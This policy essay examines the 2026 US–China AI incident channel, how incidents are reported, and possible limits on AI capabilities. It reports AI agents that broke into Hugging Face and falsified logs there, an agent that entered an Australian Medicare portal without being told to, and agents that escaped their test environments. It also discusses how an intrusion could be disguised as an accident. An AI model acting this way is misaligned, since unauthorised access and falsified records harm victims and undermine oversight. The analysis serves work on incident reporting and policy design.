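Both companies were American, and the attack did not set Washington and Beijing against each other. China still had reason to pay attention, since Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. It is also worrying that four days passed between the victim's disclosure and OpenAI's conclusion about the cause. If the agents had entered a Chinese government network instead, officials in Beijing would have had at least that long to wonder whether Washington had ordered the attack. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there, so an escaped agent can evidently cross a border.

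### The proposal of 20 September

On 21 July Reuters reported that the United States and China were planning AI talks for September. The talks would cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions that had come with competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Reuters cited five anonymous sources, who said Bessent would lead the American delegation (Quartz, 2026).

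Three days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Trump's remark that he and Xi would discuss AI. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, answered that China wanted to carry out what the two presidents had already agreed, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Wen and Ma, 2026, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*).

Chinese commentators gave a less flattering explanation, according to Asia Times (2026), saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. This account serves China's interests, but it explains the talks as a result of competition, without requiring an incident.

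Bessent presented the American proposal for an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Bessent had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), which carried Xinhua's account, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

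The officials were also preparing for the presidents' summit later that week. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) treated AI as one of several subjects on which the leaders might agree. On 9 September the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, had called the summit a "maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing and predicted few major announcements.

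### What the two governments announced

The White House released its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is from Xinhua's English-language bulletin *Urgent* (2026).

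| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

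The two accounts agree on almost everything of substance. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views, which is less than a negotiation, and both treat the channel as not yet set up. Neither passage mentions Hugging Face or any other event.

The two sides use different terms mostly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. The White House said the presidents had agreed to use his term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording and that the two sides could discuss the question further. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, the two phrases presumably cover the same incidents. But other people reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability, and by that definition no such incident has occurred yet. An agreement that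 created real obligations would need to define the term.

China may have given up more than the wording suggests. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new arrangement seemed closer to Washington's approach than to Beijing's. The journalist said Beijing had long favoured broad international rules, including ethical guidelines, while Washington preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, avoided the comparison, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制：愿同美方保持沟通交流*, 2026). He said China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and would keep talking to the United States.

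On Saturday 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China. He put the American lead at one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is longer than the seven months that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes. A president who believes his country is that far ahead has less reason to accept joint limits, though he still has reason to want warnings.

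The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This is separate from the AI channel, but if one military's AI system caused a confrontation, officers might well use the military line first.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had described the American aims at a dinner in New York on 10 November. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he wanted a channel for reporting risks and an exchange of standards for testing models. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported him saying that the talks should prevent misunderstandings and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel. The channel was evidently still unfinished more than six weeks after the announcement in Washington.

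Bessent is the only source for the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

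These versions would have very different effects. A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target. If the rule covered only the decision to launch a major operation, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of later targeting decisions to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

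The Chinese account is more general, though it does not contradict Bessent. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. This would let Beijing say later that it had accepted only a general principle. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding.

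At the APEC summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that people had to watch it and be careful, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA's quotations from the speech contain no promise about military systems. The military understanding therefore rests on one minister's recollection, in a television interview, of what the two presidents said to each other.

When the American and Soviet governments disputed the meaning of "offensive" in 1962, they at least had letters to consult. The 2024 nuclear promise is also a better precedent than the Shenzhen understanding in that it concerns a single, recognisable decision.

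The two governments had promised an AI dialogue for November, apparently separate from the Shenzhen summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese business publication, still described the next round as due that month when it was published on 24 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. Whether the meeting took place, and what the two governments decided there, is unconfirmed.

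### Did the attack produce the agreement?

The table counts days from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A Chinese scholar proposes communication mechanisms for AI incidents | −65 |
| 15 May | Trump's visit ends, with an agreement to establish an AI dialogue | −62 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | −5 to −3 |
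| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | 4 |
| 21 July | Reuters reports plans for AI talks in September | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | 41 |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes an alert system | 66 |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the incident channel | 71 |
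| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 126 |

The case for a modest emergency response rests on a change in the subject of the talks. In May Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, a problem of human misuse. In September he proposed alerts about AI incidents, which fits what had happened at Hugging Face much better. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The timing also fits, since the announcement came only 71 days after the disclosure.

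This view has some support in China. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, she mentions models that escaped their test environments, found weaknesses in other systems and used false identities, and describes such accidents as repeated warnings. Her article defends the official Chinese position on the summit.

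But Li also says the September agreement continues and deepens the dialogue that began with the San Francisco summit, and the documents and dates mostly support that description. By mid-May, the presidents had agreed on an AI dialogue and planned the Washington summit. Five people told Reuters about the September talks one day after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, and governments rarely arrange such talks overnight. The Chinese foreign ministry then attributed the talks to the presidents' earlier agreement.

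The attack did not obviously speed anything up, either. Bessent's forecast in May implied a first meeting between mid-June and 10 July. It took place on 20 September, ten weeks after that period ended. Officials may have delayed the meeting so they could use it to prepare for the summit.

The summit itself gave both governments a reason to announce something. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, an AFP report, called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and listed the AI channel alongside coal purchases, tariff reductions and two pandas. An incident channel suited the occasion because it required little of either government and sounded important. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

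Ordinary diplomacy is a better explanation for the dialogue than the attack is. But the attack may well have made an incident channel the easiest item to agree on, by giving both governments a concrete example of what they might warn each other about. Drafts of the American proposal from before 11 July would help to show whether the attack influenced the agenda. It probably did if those drafts dealt only with terrorists and stolen models, but it added little if they already contained an alert system.

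The idea came before the scare, as it did with the 1963 hotline. But in the earlier successful cases both sides felt in danger, and here that sense was weak or missing. According to AFP, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and the agents had attacked an American company without involving China.

The 71 days in 2026 don't show that the new channel was set up faster than the hotline, which took 235 days. The hotline's count ends with a detailed memorandum already in effect, while the 2026 count ends with one sentence in a fact sheet. By Bessent's account, the two governments were still building the new channel, a confidence-building measure, in November.

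### What the two governments have left open

Nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would require a warning. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the announcement, and it was still true on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face shows why the threshold matters. If a government has to report only incidents that reach the other country, Washington would not have had to warn Beijing about the attack, even though it revealed a danger that Chinese laboratories might soon face.

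Neither government has said which agency would staff the channel, or whether the staff could understand a technical report about a model. UDN names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, as the leaders of the first dialogue. The dialogue also depends on the trade negotiations it is part of, and at the September summit the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

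Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That alone would not require either side to send one. The public statements also leave out what the recipient must do, such as confirm receipt, share evidence or hold back from retaliation while the other side investigates. Without a duty to reply, a government can refuse contact, as China did in 2023 when it would not take the American defence secretary's call.

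Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts the training, release or use of any model. The nuclear promise and the Shenzhen understanding are closer to limits because they exclude certain uses of AI. But they apply to military decisions, so a laboratory could train any model without breaking them.

The two governments have published no way to verify any of these arrangements. This matters much less for a channel, whose users would soon notice if nobody answered, than for the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The best evidence of compliance would be command records showing who approved an operation and when, which neither military is likely to show the other.

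Even those records might not show whether a person had really decided, because an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would still be recorded as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned in the VOA report that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

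## How would two governments report an AI incident and establish what happened?

Before Washington or Beijing could send a warning through the incident channel they announced in September 2026, a company would have to notice what its AI agent had done and tell its own government, and officials would have to decide whether the event mattered abroad. After the warning, the two governments would still have to question each other and work out what happened. In the best-documented case of an agent breaking into a foreign government's system, almost three months passed before the victim heard anything, and most of that delay occurred inside the company.

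### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and asked an agent running on it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

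The portal's server had a flaw that let anyone send it instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent used the flaw to list files, read parts of the server's programs and settings, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

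| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
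| 22 September | OpenAI briefs Australian officials | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

Albanese's figure of 84 days between the break-in and the email counts from the American date. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* repeats the figure.

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not noticed the break-in. It found it only after the July attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI then knew about the break-in for 29 days without telling Australia. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

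After OpenAI's email, Australia took 12 days to get a proper briefing. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. The email offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

A 72-hour deadline for companies would have saved the most time. Counted from 12 August, it would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the company had not yet noticed the incident. Only closer monitoring of agents as they work would have shortened that period, and OpenAI has since promised more of it. On the Australian side, a contact point staffed at all hours, like those the Chernobyl convention requires, could have saved a week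 or more.

### From the company to its government

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to warn each other. Both countries already have some. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within about 72 hours. China also requires rapid reporting of serious incidents.

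The two American laws are state laws, but federal officials would be the ones writing to Beijing. In September OpenAI was still working on ways to report incidents to Washington, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The same article reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed incidents months late, so a channel between the two governments would face late disclosure on both sides.

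Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies may report cases with foreign victims last. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against its intentions. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* describes a separate track for complex cases, particularly those that involve outsiders. Tom's Hardware reports that this is the slow track, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The framework appeared six days after the email to Services Australia, and the six incidents published with it did not include the Medicare case.

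There are good reasons to delay publishing an account of an incident, since it could tell criminals about an unfixed flaw, but they do not apply to a private warning to the victim. A sensible law would require a short notice to the victim within 72 hours of the first serious suspicion and a full report later. If the clock started only when the company had confirmed the facts, a long investigation would postpone the deadline. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

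The government that receives the report then has to judge it, and it may be unclear which agency should do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute and concludes that none is clearly responsible for either evaluating models or conducting the diplomacy. It describes a similar problem among China's ministries and security services. Even in Australia, where the report concerned the government's own server, nine days passed before the news reached the country's AI Safety Institute.

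### Which incidents deserve a warning?

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government warns the other. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent accessing websites in either country without authorisation, sets a low threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

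A third definition comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, would define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy.

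The table applies these thresholds to five events. Some entries are judgments, because none of the definitions is precise enough to settle every case.

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Karson and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens harmless files on the other country's government website | Yes | No | No |
| Agents attack a company at home, as at Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Criminals steal a frontier model's weights and spread them | No | Only once harm follows | Yes |
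| An agent's attack shuts a hospital in the other country | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A laboratory test reveals a dangerous ability | No | No | No |

Chan's threshold would exclude near misses because it requires harm. Karson and Koh's threshold requires only danger, so it would include some near misses, but it would have excluded the Medicare break-in. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The same agent behaviour on a hospital's or a power company's server could have done much more harm, so another government would want to know about it.

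Triolo's threshold covers the Medicare case but could produce a lot of messages. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. This volume is manageable if most messages go between technical staff and never reach a minister. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders, which suggests a second, higher threshold. Using Triolo's low threshold for alerting specialists and Sisson's higher one for alerting leaders would work better than using a single threshold for both.

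None of the three thresholds covers an alarming test result. A regular exchange of information would suit such a result better than an alert, unless the developer had already released the model.

### A dialogue or a narrow channel

IAPS has published two designs. The first, by Karson and Koh, is a set of provisional recommendations published after the Beijing summit in May. They propose a channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about incidents. Using it would be voluntary, and staff would exchange routine messages to keep it in working order. The channel would cover dangers the two countries share, such as malfunctions, theft by criminals and accidental cross-border effects, and would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms.

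Under one proposal, the State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs the US nuclear risk reduction centre, which dates from the Cold War. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test the major American laboratories' models before release, would supply the expertise. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator. The existing hotlines between the two governments lack such experts, and the military one needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

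The later proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for an institution that meets regularly and has four tasks: agreeing on definitions, routinely sharing information, setting up notification procedures, and consulting after an incident. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. Karson Elmgren, who signs the earlier post by first name only, co-wrote both proposals, so their agreement on the need for notification is not independent support for it.

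Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on the US–China maritime agreement of 1998, which they take as evidence that such meetings can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. The maritime talks have survived, but they are an awkward precedent because China suspended them in 2022 and they did little to settle what happened in the EP-3 collision of 2001. A channel that worked only while the dialogue was meeting would probably fail when relations were worst.

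The narrow channel should come first because it is quicker to set up and has less for either government to cancel. But Karson and Koh rule out using it for attribution, or deciding who was responsible. In the first hours, nobody may know whether an intrusion was an accident or a hostile act, and therefore whether it belongs in the channel. The rule should let either side send a notice while the cause is still unknown. The governments could then discuss attribution under the dialogue's fourth task, consultation after an incident.

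In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would limit even the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices. They want each delegation to pair senior officials with experts, partly because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled.

### The first message and the questions after it

A first notice has to arrive early and allow the recipient to protect itself. It doesn't have to explain the cause. If the American government had received a report from OpenAI in mid-August and had a channel to Canberra, it could have sent something like this:

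> Between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC on 18 June, an AI agent that an American company was testing opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia. The company says nobody told the agent to do this. The company has found no sign so far that the agent reached personal records or kept its access, but it is still checking, and other government sites may be affected. It will send technical details directly to Services Australia's security team today. We will send an update within 48 hours. Please confirm receipt of this message and preserve the portal's logs.

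The notice gives the time in UTC, the international standard, because otherwise an Australian investigator might search the logs for the wrong day. It names the system but leaves out the flaw, the model and the commands the agent used. The sender can give those details separately to the people who repair the server, who need them. OpenAI's actual email included a short description of the flaw and went to an inbox meant for the general public.

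The sentence about what the company does not yet know also matters, because the first account may need correcting. On 24 September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. Within two weeks, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites. If a government had presented the first account as complete, it would have looked dishonest when correcting it.

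The two governments should agree in advance on a short list of follow-up questions. The recipient of a report needs to know whether the activity has stopped, which other systems the agent touched, what it copied or changed, and how to recognise the same behaviour elsewhere. The recipient should also say what its own records show. Australian ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's technical briefing, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). With such a list, officials could have asked their questions on the day they read the email.

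A joint review comes later, perhaps after a month or two, and compares the developer's records with the victim's. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that Australia has set up its own taskforce and that OpenAI has promised another, which will include independent Australian experts and work on better notification. Neither is a good model for rivals, because each side appoints its own body. The yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement are closer to what Washington and Beijing would need, since both navies brought their own evidence.

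### Telling an accident from an operation

An intelligence service could use an AI agent to break into a foreign network and then call the break-in an accident. The intrusion might look the same either way. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that agents could do such things by accident, as he said had happened there, or because someone wanted them to.

Records on both sides can help distinguish an accident from spying. The developer has the agent's task, the commands it ran, its written reasoning and the results of similar runs. The victim can see when the requests arrived, which files the intruder read and whether it left itself a way back in. In the Medicare case, the evidence fits an accident. The agent had a routine research task, tried another source first, met refusals, and took mostly aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had set up continuing access, which a spy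 would normally want.

An agent's instructions alone would not prove that a theft was unintended. An intelligence officer who wanted files from a ministry could remove the agent's safeguards and ask it a question that it could answer only with those files. In the log, the request would look innocent and the agent would appear to have stolen the files on its own.

A better test is to run the same model on the same task many times against a copy of the website. If the model breaks in fairly often without being told to, an accident is plausible. If it never does in a thousand runs, somebody probably steered it. The foreign government would have to trust that it was seeing the right model and the original settings, and the developer would have to reveal what the model can do.

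Logs from the accused side carry little weight because it could have written them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was an American operation. Washington supplies logs that point to an accident. Such logs would appear in 90 percent of real accidents, but also in 60 percent of operations, because a competent service would prepare a cover story. The odds of an operation change from 1 to 4 to

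(1/4) × (0.6/0.9) = 1/6,

which is a probability of about 14 percent. Now suppose that Beijing finds the same pattern in its own server records, and that only 10 percent of operations would leave it there. The odds fall to (1/4) × (0.1/0.9) = 1/36, or less than 3 percent. The recipient's own evidence does far more to reassure it, which is why the first notice should ask it to preserve its logs.

Even an honest developer may have false records, because agents can falsify logs, as they did at Hugging Face. Developers can reduce this risk by storing copies of the logs where an agent cannot reach them. They can also send the other side a fingerprint of the log files with the first notice. This is a short code computed from the files, which will no longer match them if anyone alters them later. It cannot show that the logs were true when the developer made the fingerprint.

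Both governments have reason to doubt each other. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal commercial secrets through computer networks to help their own companies, but the promise did not last. Kimmel observes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

An early confession may be the most persuasive evidence that an intrusion was not espionage. A spy who had got in unnoticed would have little reason to announce it, so a warning is more believable before the victim has noticed anything than after an accusation. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in if OpenAI had not written. A long delay risks losing this advantage, because the victim may discover the intrusion first.

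### Why a government might not use the channel

Officials may object that a notice reveals weaknesses in the victim's defences and in the sender's control over its models. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Keeping the flaw out of the diplomatic message would address much of this concern. Staying silent can also leave the victim exposed. The Medicare portal stayed vulnerable while OpenAI investigated, and Australia closed it only after learning of the flaw. Beijing would still learn something from a notice about what American models can do, but it might learn as much from the victim's own records, and American companies already publish many such incidents.

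A government could also use the channel to deceive, for example by reporting a small accident to distract from a larger operation, or by asking endless questions to gain time. Kimmel reports that critics of talks with Beijing see drawn-out negotiation as a way to prevent any change. A notice should therefore give the sender no privileges. The recipient may keep blocking the intruder, investigate on its own and respond as it would have without the notice. A false notice would also give the recipient a time and place to investigate, which a government trying to deceive would rather avoid. Lying would be less useful but could still work, and a government that treated every notice as true would be worse off than one with no channel.

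The last worry is that nobody will answer. According to Karson and Koh, Beijing did not answer American calls on the presidential hotline after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the EP-3 collision, nor on the military line in the balloon incident of 2023. Supporters of hotlines reply that Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, as War on the Rocks notes. That shows a hotline can work between enemies, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would answer.

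Karson and Koh propose housing the channel in civilian agencies and using it regularly outside emergencies, though they admit that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks. Written messages would help more. After the EP-3 collision, Washington wanted its crew back, and Beijing could show its anger by not answering the phone. But a written warning that an AI agent is inside a Chinese network is useful to the engineers who read it, even if their government refuses to reply.

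## Which AI capabilities would the agreement restrict?

A warning helps the other government protect itself, but to prevent a repeat, the two governments would have to restrict how AI systems are used or developed. The quickest restriction is to suspend the kind of system involved in the incident, which a company can do within hours. A cap on the computing power used for training would limit far more development, but it would not affect existing models, including the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

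The table lists six candidate limits, roughly from broadest to narrowest. The military ban comes last because it restricts how armed forces use AI but not how AI is developed. The start times are estimates.

| Limit | What it forbids | Earliest start | Useful work it stops | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension after an incident | Running the model involved, or close relatives of it, with the same tools | Hours to days | Security testing and services that use the model | Retrain the model slightly and rename it |
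| Release restriction | Offering the public a model with dangerous cyber or biological abilities | Days to weeks | Outside research and defence | Release a smaller model that imitates it |
| Training without internet access | Connecting agents in training to live outside systems | Days | Training agents for web tasks | Call the work testing |
| Limit on automated AI research | Letting AI systems run AI experiments without a person's approval | Months | Safety research as well as other AI research | Call the work ordinary programming |
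| Compute threshold | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | Days to order, longer to check | New general-purpose models | Use better algorithms, or more compute after training |
| Military ban | Letting AI launch nuclear weapons or start a major attack | At once, as a statement | Very little | Have an officer approve every recommendation |

### Suspending the system that caused the scare

A suspension needs a definition of "the same kind of system". If it covered only the exact model from the incident, the developer could retrain that model slightly and carry on, but covering every agent that can run code would shut down a good deal of ordinary commercial programming. A workable rule might cover any model made from the same weights, with the same tools and a similar task. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop testing how well the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face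 could break into computer systems.

Companies can stop training new models quickly. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after disclosing that their models had hacked outsiders. The pauses did not bind any competitor, and the two companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards.

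A joint suspension is harder to justify to the country that had no accident. If an American company's agent escaped, Beijing would have to stop Chinese developers from running similar tests, even though they were not at fault. Beijing might still agree if it believed that Chinese agents could escape too. A long suspension would also make everyone less safe in one respect, because developers use these tests to learn what a model can do before criminals find out.

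### Keeping dangerous models off the market

A release restriction would apply to a model that could, for example, guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The rule should treat selling access to the model differently from publishing its weights. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

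The US government already restricts some AI model releases. According to the Center for American Progress, its export controls took Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework for such decisions is secret and exempts Chinese open-weight models.

A joint rule would have to cover open-weight models, which would restrict China more than the United States. Releasing models for free download is central to China's AI strategy, while the leading American laboratories keep their weights private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

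Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing rules. The United States would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, partly through the release limits. That seems optimistic, since Beijing isn't allowed to read the framework and so cannot judge it.

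The American government has shown the most interest in this kind of limit. Bessent has said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither the US nor China wants terrorists to have a model with these capabilities.

The restriction would also keep useful tools from defenders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that current models have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Software makers, banks and hospitals could get access months before everyone else to give them time to repair their systems.

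A release restriction would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running those agents in its own tests. A developer could also avoid the restriction through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model might appear harmless until somebody trained it further.

### Training agents without the open internet

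Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Some of these tasks involve real websites. A pause on using them would require developers to train on recorded copies of websites or simulated networks instead. It could start within days, because engineers can close outside connections and save a partly trained model to continue later. Agents for shopping, travel booking and online research would probably be affected most, since recorded pages soon go out of date.

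The pause would have to cover testing as well as training, because the Medicare break-in and the attack on Hugging Face both happened during tests. Banning deliberate outside connections would not be enough, since agents have escaped from environments that were supposed to contain them. Developers should have to block every route out and report any agent that finds one.

Six American companies have promised a milder version. According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House, they agreed in early December to announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the month. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The promise does not apply to Chinese companies, and a roadmap is only a plan, but once it is written, the two governments could use it as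 a starting point for a joint rule.

The pause would not cover commercial agents that already browse the web for customers. A government that wanted to stop them too would have to use the broader suspension, at a much higher cost.

### Limiting AI systems that do AI research

Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones. If AI systems took over the whole process, each generation might produce a better one faster than people could check it, a possibility known as recursive self-improvement. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it does not describe how the pacing would work.

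The main difficulty is deciding which work counts as automated AI research. A model that chooses an experiment, runs it on thousands of chips and uses the result to change its successor is doing research, while one that suggests a line of code to an engineer is an ordinary programming tool. The two governments could require a person to approve any experiment that uses more than a certain amount of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives this approach some support, because researchers have to run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, and restricting compute may slow them down.

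A laboratory could easily cheat by recording the work as software maintenance, or by having one employee approve hundreds of experiments in a morning. Almost all of this would happen on the company's own computers, where a foreign government could see very little. The limit would also slow research on how to control AI, which some companies hope to automate.

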